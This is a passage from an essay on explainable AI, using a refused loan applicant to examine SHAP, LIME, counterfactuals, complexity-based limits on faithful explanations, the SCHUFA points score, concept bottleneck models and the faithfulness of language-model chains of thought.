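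Günther and colleagues therefore measure how flexible the remaining models are. Suppose we draw some applicants at random and decide by coin flip whether each should get a loan. If one of the remaining models can reproduce the coin flips however they land, the recipient has learned nothing about how the bank treats those people. The Rademacher complexity of the set of models measures how well the best-matching model reproduces the flips on average. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it lowers this complexity. The explanation "the bank refused you because its model refused you" is perfectly faithful but uninformative by this measure.

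The standard methods are also uninformative unless the recipient knows that the model is simple. SHAP values tell him nothing if he knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. The proof relies on the fact that Steve's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with him, such as the same income to the cent. A deep enough tree can produce the required SHAP values for Steve while giving any outputs at all to the people in a random sample, since almost none of them will share an exact value with him. Ordinary counterfactuals are also uninformative when the model could be any continuous function. So are explanations that report the slope of the model's output at Steve's application, which Günther and colleagues use to stand in for LIME. If the output has tiny, steep ripples, the slope at one point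 describes only a ripple.

The explanations become informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow or that the slopes change gradually, or if they come with a guarantee that covers a whole region around the application rather than a single point. The bank might certify that its explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of Steve's application. Or it might certify that no change smaller than the one in its letter would have got him the loan, which turns an ordinary counterfactual into the strict kind.

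One might object that Steve only wants to know about his own refusal, not to reconstruct the bank's model. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods calculate an explanation from the model's behaviour on other applications, so nobody can judge the explanation in isolation from that behaviour. This reply is reasonable for LIME and SHAP but less convincing for counterfactuals. If the bank tells Steve that he would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt, he can use that information even if he can infer nothing about anyone else.

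The theorem about SHAP also assumes that inputs vary continuously, but many entries in a credit file have only a few possible values, such as whether the applicant owns a home. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative when the model is constant on the cells of a known grid. An explanation can be informative without being enough to act on, though. In the table, the Shapley values rule out every model in which the gap between the middle rows isn't 0.05, but they don't tell Steve whether to pay off his debt. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much information an explanation carries to future work.

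### The "bait and switch"

The legal case against these methods predates that theorem. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that explainable AI promises people the reasons for a decision but gives them something else. They call its explanations "insincere-by-design" and say they can neither reveal the actual reasons nor guide what people do next.

The main example is a fictional law school that admits students based on their undergraduate grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. The school has data on 150 students. A simple linear rule misclassifies nine of them and a small neural network misclassifies six, so the school uses the network. It explains the network's decisions with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary near the average applicant. By that line, a student with an LSAT score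 of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. A student who relied on the explanation could reapply with 3.2 and be rejected again.

LIME would draw a separate line for each student, which addresses that example. But Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse, because two rejected students who compare letters may find that the rule in one student's letter would have admitted the other student. Babic and Cohen liken this to a man whose date tells him she never goes out with anyone under six feet, and who later sees her with someone five foot eight.

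The comparison is not quite fair. A complicated rule can be more sensitive to debt for one applicant than for another, so a school could honestly report different weights in two letters. It would be insincere to present the weights for one applicant as the rule itself. Babic and Cohen themselves suggest an honest wording, in which the school says that the formula it gives is a linear approximation of the one it applied, and not the actual formula.

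Babic and Cohen also compare LIME and SHAP to a clerk. A prisoner asks the clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone granted parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives that as the reason. But the pattern could be a coincidence, and if the successful prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, the clerk could have cited that instead.

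The clerk only observed, whereas LIME runs experiments, changing one set of inputs after another and recording what the model does. If T-shirt colour were an input that the model ignored, switching it off would change nothing, and with enough samples LIME would give it a weight close to zero. LIME is therefore considerably better than the clerk at finding which inputs matter. But its weights can still be wrong for applicants slightly different from this one, and they can still hide the effect of a combination of inputs.

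Babic and Cohen also respond to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a bank owes a rejected applicant a legitimate reason for the refusal, but not necessarily the one that caused it. They imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences out of racism and cites their lack of remorse each time. Lack of remorse may be a legitimate reason in every case, but the judge never cites it against white defendants, and only the real reason would expose this unequal treatment.

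They accept that human judges often don't know their own reasons, so the law can't fairly demand them. They argue that machines are different because people can choose to build an interpretable model. But they don't favor requiring such models everywhere, because in some fields that would make decisions less accurate. Writing with Savulescu in 2026, the two took a position much closer to Hadfield's.

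### Finding faults in a model

The developers of these methods also recommend them for uses other than letters to applicants. Lundberg and Lee say that interpreting a model's output can show how to improve the model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe medical data in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate with their diagnoses. A model could score well by relying on the ID. An engineer would struggle to notice this from the predictions, but would see it at once if the ID appeared in an explanation.

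Their best evidence comes from a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of its test messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the program's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages.

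Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people recruited online, with no training in machine learning, to compare explanations from the two versions and choose the one that would work better in the real world. Most chose correctly, even though the other version had the higher test score. A cruder explanation method also helped, though less than LIME. In another experiment, similar recruits read LIME's explanations and marked words for deletion. Each series of three rounds took about 11 minutes, and the retrained programs then did much better on web pages that the recruits had never seen.

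The wolf and husky study is weaker evidence because the researchers deliberately built the reliance on snow into the model. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Günther and colleagues say that their theorem also applies to debugging, since an explanation that is uninformative to a suspicious applicant is equally uninformative to an honest engineer. The newsgroup experiment shows that engineers can still benefit from one, because they don't have to rely on the explanation alone. They can treat "Posting" as a lead, delete the word, retrain the program and measure it on new data to find out whether the lead was false. A review panel that can rerun Steve's application could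 also test an explanation. Steve has only the letter, and he can test it only by paying off the debt and reapplying.

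## Can an explanation of a high-performing model be both short and true?

Steve needs a letter he can read in a few minutes, and the bank wants a model that makes few mistakes. Meeting both aims can make it impossible for the letter to be completely accurate. Suzuki and Wang proved that if an AI system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable to people and completely faithful to its behaviour.

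Suzuki and Wang expect people to give up complete faithfulness. Nobody can simplify human language to suit a chatbot, and few users would accept poor answers or unreadable explanations. They conclude that AI governance should start from the premise that explanations are never completely faithful. If they are right, Steve's letter will always leave something out. But everything in the letter could still be true, and the missing part may have had no effect on his refusal.

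### What the theorem measures

The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the complexity of a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A text that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no pattern, so any program that prints it must more or less contain it. The theorem uses a conditional version, C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that prints the output y when given the input x. An environment is complex if C(y|x) is large on average for the questions x and correct answers y that occur in it.

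Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity, 1/Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 on that question. The theorem uses the logarithm of perplexity, which in this example is 3 bits (base 2). Lower is better, and the logarithm is zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1.

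An explanation is completely faithful, in their sense, if a program fixed in advance can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. This excludes mere labels, such as a serial number that distinguishes one model from all others, because nobody could work out from the label what the model would do.

People can't interpret an explanation that is too long to read. This modest assumption is enough for the argument, which doesn't require a definition of an interpretable explanation. Someone who read English day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with a billion parameters, which is small in 2026, takes up 16 billion bits in a common format. The parameters are a completely faithful explanation of the model, but reading them at that rate would take four years.

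### Why the inequality holds

For any model, any input x and any output y, the theorem states that

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here e is a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x, and |e| is its length in characters. L is the most bits any one character takes, which is 7 for plain English text. The constant c is the same for every model, input and output.

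The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer:

1. The program contains the explanation and uses it to calculate the probability of each possible answer.
2. It assigns short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones. An answer with probability 1/8 gets a code of about 3 bits, and in general the code has about −log Q(y|x) bits.
3. The program also contains the code for y, so it can look up y and print it.

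This program is roughly as long as the explanation and the code combined. The term 2 log(L|e| + 1) is the length needed to mark where the explanation ends, and c is the length of the parts of the program that never change. Since C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y, it can't be greater than the length of this one. So if C(y|x) is large, either the code is long, which means the model predicted badly, or the explanation is long.

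Suppose a company stores a random 1,000-character password in a model, and the model recites it perfectly whenever an employee asks. No short program could print the password. A completely faithful explanation must let the reader work out the exact output, so it would need about 1,000 characters. Suzuki and Wang use a similar case, with one fixed answer that no short program can print, to show that the theorem can require a long explanation even when nothing about the answer is random. But the eight words "it recites the password that the company stored" explain the model's answer well.

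Suzuki and Wang also prove that a complicated world does not always make a good model hard to explain. They describe environments in which the true probabilities take an enormously long program to state, yet a simple model with a short and completely faithful explanation predicts almost as well as any model could. The complexity in these environments comes from tiny changes to the probabilities of two answers, which a model can ignore with almost no loss in performance. This is why they measure the complexity of individual answers rather than the environment's whole rule.

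### Rao's limit on regulation

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, also used Kolmogorov complexity but did not consider how well the model performs. Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and is simple enough for people to interpret. If the explanation has a shorter minimum description than the model, the two must differ on at least one input. Otherwise they would be the same function, and their minimum descriptions would be the same length.

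Rao concludes from results like this that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. Rao also argues that some current proposals implicitly require standards that are mathematically impossible to meet.

That would be a fair objection to a law that required a short explanation to match a complex model on every conceivable input, but it is a weak objection to one that required a bank to tell Steve why it refused him. A single disagreement between the explanation and the model is enough to satisfy the theorem, and it might concern an applicant who will never exist. Rao also shows that an explanation that only has to fit the model near one case can do at least as well as one that has to fit everywhere.

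If a model's output changes gradually, one can always approximate it by dividing each input into bands and recording the output for every combination of bands. With 17 inputs and ten bands for each, the record would have 10¹⁷ entries. In the same work, Rao argues that this exponential growth shows why models with many inputs are so hard to explain. But 10¹⁷ is only the number of entries this method needs, and many models have much shorter descriptions. Rao also claims a matching minimum length for the description of every model of this kind. That can't be right as stated, because a model that refuses everybody has an exact one-sentence description.

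Rao's argument leaves open whether a complex model with no short equivalent could be replaced by a different, simple model that performs just as well. Suzuki and Wang's theorem shows that in a sufficiently complex environment, no such simple model exists. But neither theorem can establish that a particular bank has no simple alternative. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and a credit model with 1,650 decision trees might have a far shorter equivalent that nobody has found. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment. Their evidence that human language is complex enough for their theorem to apply is that computers wrote poorly until large language models arrived. That suggests that nobody knew how to make a short program write well, but it doesn't show that no such program exists.

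### How little the theorem demands for one decision

The inequality sets a minimum length for the explanation of a single case, but that minimum is never much longer than the answer being explained. For any output, there is a program that consists of the instruction "print the following" and then the output itself, so C(y|x) can exceed the length of the output by at most a constant. Suzuki and Wang don't draw this consequence, but it follows from their definitions. For a 300-word answer from a chatbot, the theorem could at most require an explanation of roughly 300 words, which anyone could read.

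Steve's output is one of two words, which a single bit can record, so we can learn almost nothing about his letter from the theorem. Even the short statement "The model refuses this applicant with certainty" counts as a completely faithful explanation of his case, because it gives the exact probability of each outcome, but it is of no use to him.

The minimum length of an explanation rises when it has to cover many people. We can treat a whole batch of applications as a single input and the list of results as a single output. Pratama and Tseng tested their credit model on 6,517 applications, and a list of who repaid and who defaulted takes at most 6,517 bits, or about 930 characters, the length of a long paragraph. For a million applications, the upper limit would be around 25,000 words. The minimum length would come near these limits only if repayment followed no pattern that a short program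 could capture and the model still predicted it perfectly. Their model missed 364 defaulters, and each miss adds to the perplexity and so lowers the minimum length.

The constant c weakens the theorem further. It is negative, and its magnitude includes three times the length of the program that turns explanations into probabilities. That program could be short for explanations in a formal language, but for a letter in ordinary English it would have to interpret English, and the programs that do this best are language models with billions of parameters. A constant of that size would outweigh the complexity of any single answer. The inequality therefore allows a short explanation to convey a great deal to a reader who already knows a lot.

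The theorem also uses a weaker definition of faithfulness than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because it concerns what the model outputs rather than how it gets there. Suppose two banks' programs refuse exactly the same people, but one checks the purpose of the loan before the debts and the other checks the debts first. Any explanation that is completely faithful to one program, in Suzuki and Wang's sense, is completely faithful to both. However, "we refused you because of your debts" could be a true account of how a program reached its decision and still fail their definition, because nobody could calculate the applicant's score from it. Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem extends to a model's internal workings if the numbers inside the network count as part of its output. The output would then be vastly longer, and a complete explanation might have to be too.

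The paper leaves partly faithful explanations to future work. Steve is likely to get only that kind, so he can't use the theorem to work out how good his letter could be.

### Useful falsehoods in science

Some philosophers argue that an explanation can omit things, or even misrepresent them, and still give people real understanding. They cite idealised scientific models. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. Both assumptions are false, but the law's predictions are close to the truth under ordinary conditions, and a student who learns it understands something about gases. Biologists use even less realistic assumptions to model why vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed. They treat sharing as a repeated game between two players in an infinite population that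 reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false of real bats, but the model shows how sharing can benefit a bat that shares only with those that share in return.

LIME's straight line could work in a similar way. It is simple enough to grasp, gives zero weight to factors that make no important difference, and focuses on small changes to the application, which are the ones Steve could realistically make. This is a good answer to the objection that LIME can't explain a network merely because it does a different calculation, since the same objection would mean that the gas law couldn't explain anything.

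The comparison shows only that such explanations can succeed, and Steve's letter lacks some of what makes the gas law trustworthy. Physicists can ignore the attraction between molecules in a thin gas because they know the molecules are mostly far apart. They also know when the law stops working, and they have a more accurate equation for those conditions. LIME may leave out a factor only because the user asked for a short list. A linear explanation also can't show that factors mattered in combination, so it would misrepresent the first of the two models in the previous section, which refused Steve mainly because he had a low income and high debt together.

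Scientists also know when they are using an idealisation. A biologist who models an infinite population of bats knows that real populations are finite. But to Steve, a letter that lists "the main reasons for our decision" doesn't look like an approximation. He also doesn't share the bank's view of what is worth leaving out. A biologist can ignore the details of reproduction because she is asking about something else, but a detail that the bank finds distracting may be the one Steve could prove wrong.

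In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez discusses surrogate models that imitate an entire system rather than one decision. He compares short lists of rules and small decision trees to the very simple "toy" models that scientists use for teaching and exploration. He prefers these surrogates to LIME and SHAP because methods that explain single decisions are fragile. He cites work in which adding the same amount to all the input data made several methods give wrong attributions. He thinks people should at least combine surrogates of the whole system with explanations of single decisions.

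Páez also points out that in science, a toy model and a full-scale model both represent the same part of the world, such as a gas. A surrogate instead represents another model, which may have learned only correlations that help it predict. It can therefore be an excellent guide to the bank's model without explaining why people default. Páez treats the surrogate as a tool that doesn't have to resemble its target's structure, and he measures the understanding it gives by what people can do with it, such as predicting what the system will do or judging when to rely on it.

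This standard suits someone who wants to know how a system generally behaves. Páez says that methods of this kind explain a system's capabilities, while local methods explain its decisions. A small tree might agree with the bank's model on 95% of applicants but disagree about Steve. A simple tree is most likely to get unusual applicants wrong, and they may also need an explanation most. Small trees and rule lists also need inputs that mean something to the reader, which rules out many systems. Developers who choose the factors for a simple linear model one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. A slight change in the training data can alter a whole tree, and a tree large enough to be accurate may no longer be simple. Páez thinks only studies with users can show when that happens.

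### Checking that the missing part did not matter

Unlike biologists studying how vampire bats evolved, the bank can rerun the process it is explaining. It can run Steve's application again as often as it likes to find out whether its letter left out anything that affected the result, so a bank that never checks is harder to excuse.

If the letter mentions only Steve's debt, the bank can check that explanation by keeping his debt the same, changing everything else and seeing whether the model still refuses him. The two models from the previous section refuse anyone whose probability of refusal is above 0.40. Under the first model, with Steve's debt and an ordinary income, the probability falls to 0.25 and he gets the loan. His income mattered, so the letter left out part of the reason. Under the second model, the probability is still 0.425, so his debt was enough for a refusal whatever his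 income.

That isn't enough to make the letter good, because the second model would still refuse Steve if he cleared his debt. The bank also has to test the model by changing only the factor named in the letter. If the model still refuses him, the letter has left out another reason.

For the first model, a letter that passes both checks could say, "We refused you because you have a low income and high debts. Neither alone would have led us to refuse you." For the second, it could say that his income and his debts were each enough for a refusal. Both letters are short and true, and they tell Steve what the Shapley values did not show. Neither gives his exact score, which he doesn't need.

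A real credit model has more inputs, so the bank would have to sample. It could keep the factors named in the letter and fill in the rest from 1,000 other applications. If the model refuses all 1,000 versions, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such substitutions would change the result. If the model approves 200 of them, the letter needs another factor, and the bank can keep adding factors until the model approves almost none. That might take two factors for one applicant and twelve for another. This number is a practical measure of how short a true explanation of that refusal can be, which neither theorem can provide. The applicant may not be able to follow a letter with twelve interacting factors, in which case the bank can't give him an explanation that is both short and sufficient.

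The result depends on which substitutions the bank tries. As with SHAP, values borrowed from other people can produce combinations that no real applicant has, and the model's behaviour in those cases may be irrelevant. If the bank keeps only realistic combinations, it may have too few to test. It should at least tell Steve, or whoever reviews his complaint, which substitutions it used.

When either of two reasons would be enough for a decision, even a thorough search of this kind can't show which one the model used. Suppose a bank's program refuses every applicant from a certain ethnic group, and then every remaining applicant with high debts. If an applicant belongs to the group and has high debts, changing only his debts wouldn't change the refusal, and further tests could reveal that his ethnicity was also enough for a refusal. He would then have grounds for a complaint. But a program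 that checked debts first would give the same results in every test, so the bank would have to look at how the program works to find out which check led to his refusal.

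## Can a system be built so that the reasons it states make the decision?

If a bank can't tell which of two checks led it to refuse an applicant, someone has to look inside its program. That is easy when the program is a short table of points, but not when it is 1,650 decision trees. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should build readable models from the start, rather than explain black boxes, which are models whose calculations are secret or too complicated to follow. Rudin thinks explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

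One argument for interpretable models is that they need no separate explanation, because their own calculation is the explanation. A separate explanation may give a false account to anyone about whom it disagrees with the complicated model. If it agreed with the model about everybody, the bank could discard the model and use the explanation instead.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that machine learning developed for tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where a mistake does little harm. In high-stakes decisions, a single mistake may be too many. The paper therefore recommends always aiming for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, and questions whether such decisions ever need a black box.

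### A score that people can add up

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a score that it says people can calculate themselves without statistical expertise. A consumer lawyer quoted in Leitz's *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score* says the bureau used to draw on more than 250 features. The new score adds up points for twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999.

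Suppose Steve lives in Germany and wants a mobile phone contract. The phone company accepts anyone with a SCHUFA score of at least 709 points, where the "good" class begins according to mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. Steve and the company's rule are invented, but the points for each criterion come from *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026).

| Criterion | Steve's record | Points | Maximum |
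|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | Over 20 years | 69 | 69 |
| Oldest credit card | Over 15 years | 81 | 81 |
| Time at current address | Six months | 0 | 94 |
| Newest revolving credit line | None | 36 | 36 |
| Account and card inquiries, past year | Three | 0 | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | One | 99 | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | None | 66 | 66 |
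| Longest time left on an instalment loan | Seven years | 0 | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | One open | 0 | 19 |
| Mortgage | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | Done | 38 | 38 |
| Total | | 653 | 999 |

Steve is 56 points short, so the company refuses him. If he paid off his loan, he would gain 61 points for having no time left on it and 19 for having repaid it, which would take him to 733 and get him the contract. A mortgage would add 55 points and leave him at 708, one point short. If the three inquiries were about someone else with the same name, deleting them would raise his score to 770.

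The table passes the test of truth, because the score is calculated only by adding up these points. The points for each criterion don't depend on the others, so the table can't obscure the effect of a combination, as Shapley values can. The one exception is an unpaid default, which stops SCHUFA from calculating a score at all. The company could still mislead Steve by sending him only a "main reason", because he lost 346 points across five criteria and it could pick any of them.

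The table takes only addition to follow, but some people still have complaints about the new score. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, analyses complaints brought to advice centres between March and May. The centres recorded especially striking cases, so these can't show how common the problems are. Several people's ratings fell when the new score replaced the old one, and they couldn't find out why. The table explains how the new score is calculated, but it can't explain the change because the old formula was never published.

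Other people understood the criteria well enough to object to them. One asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another complained that the credit-card criterion rewards people for living on borrowed money. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695, and none of the twelve criteria covers savings or income. These complaints are evidence that the score meets the test of relevance, because it gives people something specific to dispute.

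SCHUFA's system does worst on openness. One man wrote to SCHUFA in early April to ask for information and a correction, and had heard nothing a month later. Another could have the age of his address corrected only if he paid for an official certificate. SCHUFA told a third that his score was correct and could not change. These problems come from how SCHUFA handles complaints rather than from its formula, so the same formula with a responsive complaints office might pass.

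### Which score made the decision?

The phone company in the example used only the published score, but real companies may use other information. Hampel and Heck, in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt*, an investigation for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, point out that SCHUFA's press release in the spring opened with the words "one score". But the bureau also sells a separate mortgage score, which consumers can't see in its app.

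SCHUFA replied that it had never promised a single score. dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* reports that SCHUFA plans to cut its roughly 50 scores to a few, with the new one making up a good 80% by the end of 2028. SCHUFA says it will publish the mortgage score's criteria once that score matters to consumers. According to the news report *Bericht*, SCHUFA sends the mortgage score about 300 times a week and the new score about 300,000 times.

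So the mortgage score affects few people for now, but two other gaps affect more. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's partner companies would use the new score at first, and that banks would not use it before 2028. Lenders also apply their own rules. Some large customers buy summary data from SCHUFA, such as the total of a person's loans, and put it into their own risk models. If Steve's bank did that, he would learn very little about why it refused him by checking his 653 points.

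### Why those weights?

Steve can see that he lost 94 points for moving house, but not why he lost 94 rather than 20, or any at all. SCHUFA says that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. This correlation supports using time at an address to predict them, but doesn't show that moving makes anyone a worse payer. Some of the weights also depend on the designers' decisions. SCHUFA says it halved the weight of inquiries, from 40% in its bank score to around 20%, partly because people now shop online more. The two inquiry rows in the table make up 216 of the 999 points, or about 22%.

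The table gives the motivating reasons for the score, but it can't show whether they are also normative reasons, meaning good grounds for trusting someone less.

The same question applies to a black box, which also hides which weights need defending. Because the address row is visible, a critic can ask for the default rates of people whose records match except for a recent move, and SCHUFA could publish them. Even a sound statistic might not settle the matter. A 22-year-old told an advice centre that the score treats ordinary features of being young as risks. He can't have held a credit card for 15 years, however carefully he pays his bills. He could make this argument about fairness only because he knew what the score counted.

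### What readable models cost in accuracy

A lender will also want to know how many bad loans a readable model would approve. SCHUFA says independent experts have confirmed the "selectivity" of its procedures, meaning how well the procedures separate people who pay from people who don't. It gives no figure with that statement, so lenders can't tell from it how the move from more than 250 features to twelve criteria changed selectivity.

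On Pratama and Tseng's credit data, their logistic regression got 16.0% of the test applications wrong, compared with 6.2% for the complicated model.

But logistic regression is only one kind of readable model. It gives each number a single weight, so it can't easily represent a risk that stays flat and then jumps once debts pass half of income. A points table can represent that jump by giving each band of debt its own points. It can also have a row for people who have both low income and high debts, as in the first of the two models that SHAP couldn't distinguish. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Until someone builds a good points table for the same applications, the gap of about ten percentage points is better evidence about logistic regression than about readable models in general.

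A black box's test score can also overstate its accuracy. When researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained the program that sorted messages about Christianity and atheism, it did worse on its original test but better on new web pages. Someone who compared only the test scores would have concluded that retraining made the program less accurate. In a readable model, a large weight on the word "Posting" would have been obvious before anyone used the model.

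These replies are strongest when the inputs already mean something, as income and debt do. A photograph reaches a model as millions of brightness values, and a table of points for each would be useless because no single pixel means anything to a reader. Free text has a similar problem, since the same word can count for or against someone depending on the sentence. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that Rudin wrote when people could still choose between a black box and an interpretable model, and that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. For pictures and documents, designers have therefore tried to let the network read the input but not make the decision.

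### Deciding from named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network assigns a value to each concept in a named list, and a simple model then computes the decision from those values alone. For a knee X-ray, the network might report bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the simple model might grade the arthritis using a weighted sum of those values. If a doctor sees no bone spurs on the X-ray, she can correct that value, and the simple model will recalculate the grade.

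In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used this design to grade knee X-rays and identify birds in photographs, and reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks. The design suited both tasks because the datasets included labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and specialists already describe knees and birds by lists of features. Where nobody can name the features that matter, or afford to label them, the second part has too little information to work from.

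Even with good concepts, the values can carry information that their names don't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a bank's network reads applicants' statements and gives each person a value between 0 and 1 for "high debt". It gives 0.91 to indebted people from one district and 0.93 to equally indebted people from another, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.92. The bank's records would show "high debt" for both groups, but the bank would refuse only the second group because of its district, which isn't on the list of concepts. A network can learn to do this when designers train both parts together to predict who will default, because the training rewards passing on any information that improves the prediction.

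The bank could round every value to yes or no, so that people with the same answers get the same decision. That prevents the leak in this example, but not every kind of leakage. Twelve yes-or-no concepts allow 4,096 combinations, many of which match no real applicant, and a network trained to predict defaults could use some of them to encode other information. It is safer to train the first part only to get the concepts right and then keep it fixed while training the second, because training then doesn't reward the network for encoding the district.

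It might still make mistakes that follow the same pattern, such as estimating debt partly from the address because the two went together in its training data. To catch that, the bank would have to compare the network's answers with people's readings of the full statements, district by district. If the model becomes less accurate once the leak is closed, the drop shows how much the model was relying on the district. The bank can then add the district to the list and defend its use, or do without it.

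### Letting a language model read and a separate model decide

Public authorities often have written rules for their decisions, so they don't need to learn the second part from data. A language model can read the file and fill in a form, and an ordinary program can apply the rules to the form. This would help the family that applied for public housing when it had too many assets and already had a suitable home. A program that checks every rule can list both grounds, whereas the language model that explained the refusal named only one. The program's list would also be correct whether or not a language model's written reasoning determines the model's answers.

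Strict rules need definite facts, but case files are often unclear. Leonelli therefore proposes Glassbox, a design in which a Bayesian network makes the decision. This is a diagram with arrows between variables that depend on each other, plus tables that give each variable's probabilities based on the variables pointing to it. Experts and legal authorities would draw up the diagram before the system handled any cases, and changing it would need official authorisation.

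Leonelli works through an imaginary application for a benefit:

1. The language model reads the file. It reports with high confidence that the applicant is unemployed, is a resident and has paid contributions for 18 months, but it also finds unclear signs of a regular income.
2. The Bayesian network compares these reports. Unemployment and a regular income rarely go together, so it flags the income.
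3. The system asks the language model to look again, this time only at evidence of income such as bank statements and freelance contracts. The model now reports that there was none.
4. The network calculates a probability for each condition: 0.91 for unemployment, 0.83 for no income, 0.97 for residence and 0.88 for contributions. It gives a probability of 0.87 that the applicant is eligible.
5. A language model puts the result into ordinary words, and the applicant can challenge any of the steps.

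The network would treat each report from the language model as evidence that shifts a probability, not as fact. Suppose one unemployed applicant in ten has a regular income, and the language model's reading multiplies the odds of an income by four. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31%. This protects applicants from an overconfident misreading, but applicants whose true circumstances are rare would need stronger evidence than others to be believed.

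From the record, the applicant can see which condition to contest, which he couldn't do from a list of SHAP values. He can't yet check the result. If the law required all four conditions, the probability of meeting them all could not exceed 0.83, the probability of the least certain one, so a result of 0.87 would be impossible. Either the imaginary rules sometimes allow the benefit without all four, or the numbers are only for illustration. The applicant would need the probability tables to find out which. He would also need to know how the office decides whether to pay him when the probability is 0.87. Errors could also enter when the record is reworded as a letter, as they did when Phi-2 misreported the factors in a loan decision, so he should get both.

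Leonelli has not built the system, so nobody knows how accurate it would be. Leonelli also warns that a badly drawn network would produce orderly records of wrong decisions, and that officials might trust these records more than a bare answer from a language model. A network learned from past refusals may reproduce what officials used to do rather than follow the law.

The hardest part is translating ordinary language into the network's variables, a step Leonelli calls unsolved at scale. The system might systematically miss the phrases that matter, so that a condition looks most probable exactly when the file contains no sign of it, and nothing in the network's structure would reveal the error. A concept bottleneck model has the same weakness. In both designs, the person gets a clear account of how the facts led to the decision, but not of how the system arrived at those facts.

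An applicant can challenge many of these facts without knowing which words led the language model to record them. If the record wrongly lists a regular income in March, he can produce his bank statement, and an office that accepts it can correct the entry and recalculate. He can check a claim about his own life, unlike a claim about weights inside a network. The office would still have to compare a sample of files with the forms by hand, because applicants are unlikely to report mistakes in their favour and may overlook others.

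This reply fails for concepts that call for judgement. Leonelli mentions the mental state required for criminal liability, which a system would have to infer from a narrative. Benefit rules may depend on whether someone has made a reasonable effort to find work. A bank statement cannot settle that, and once the language model enters "no" on the form, the rules may allow only one outcome. The model would then have made the decision while filling in the form, and the applicant would need its reasons for that entry.

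## When a language model writes out its reasoning, is that what produced the answer?

When a language model enters "no" under "reasonable effort to find work", no bank statement can prove the entry wrong, but there may be a record of how the model reached it. Many language models now write a chain of thought, a text in which they work towards an answer before giving it. For this applicant, the text might note that he sent two applications in three months and missed an interview, and conclude that this wasn't a reasonable effort. If that text produced the entry, he can dispute it, perhaps because he was in hospital on the day of the interview. A chain of thought could have produced the entry because it comes first, unlike an explanation he requests afterwards.

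### Two routes to an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs all the text so far through its network once, so what it has already written is an input to what it writes next. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an algebra question describes an imaginary country where 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The question asks what percentage of the population owns at least four. The model writes that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, and then only has to pick the option that matches the figure it has written.

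The question is still on the page as well, though. The model could work out its answer directly from the question while choosing the final token, and it would then give the same answer whatever the reasoning contained. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call this a shortcut. In faithful reasoning, they argue, information has to travel from the prompt (P), which is the text the user supplies, through the chain of thought (C) to the answer (A). They set three requirements:

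1. Sufficiency. The chain determines the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
2. Completeness. Once we know the chain, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
3. Necessity. The answer depends causally on the chain, so changing the chain changes the answer.

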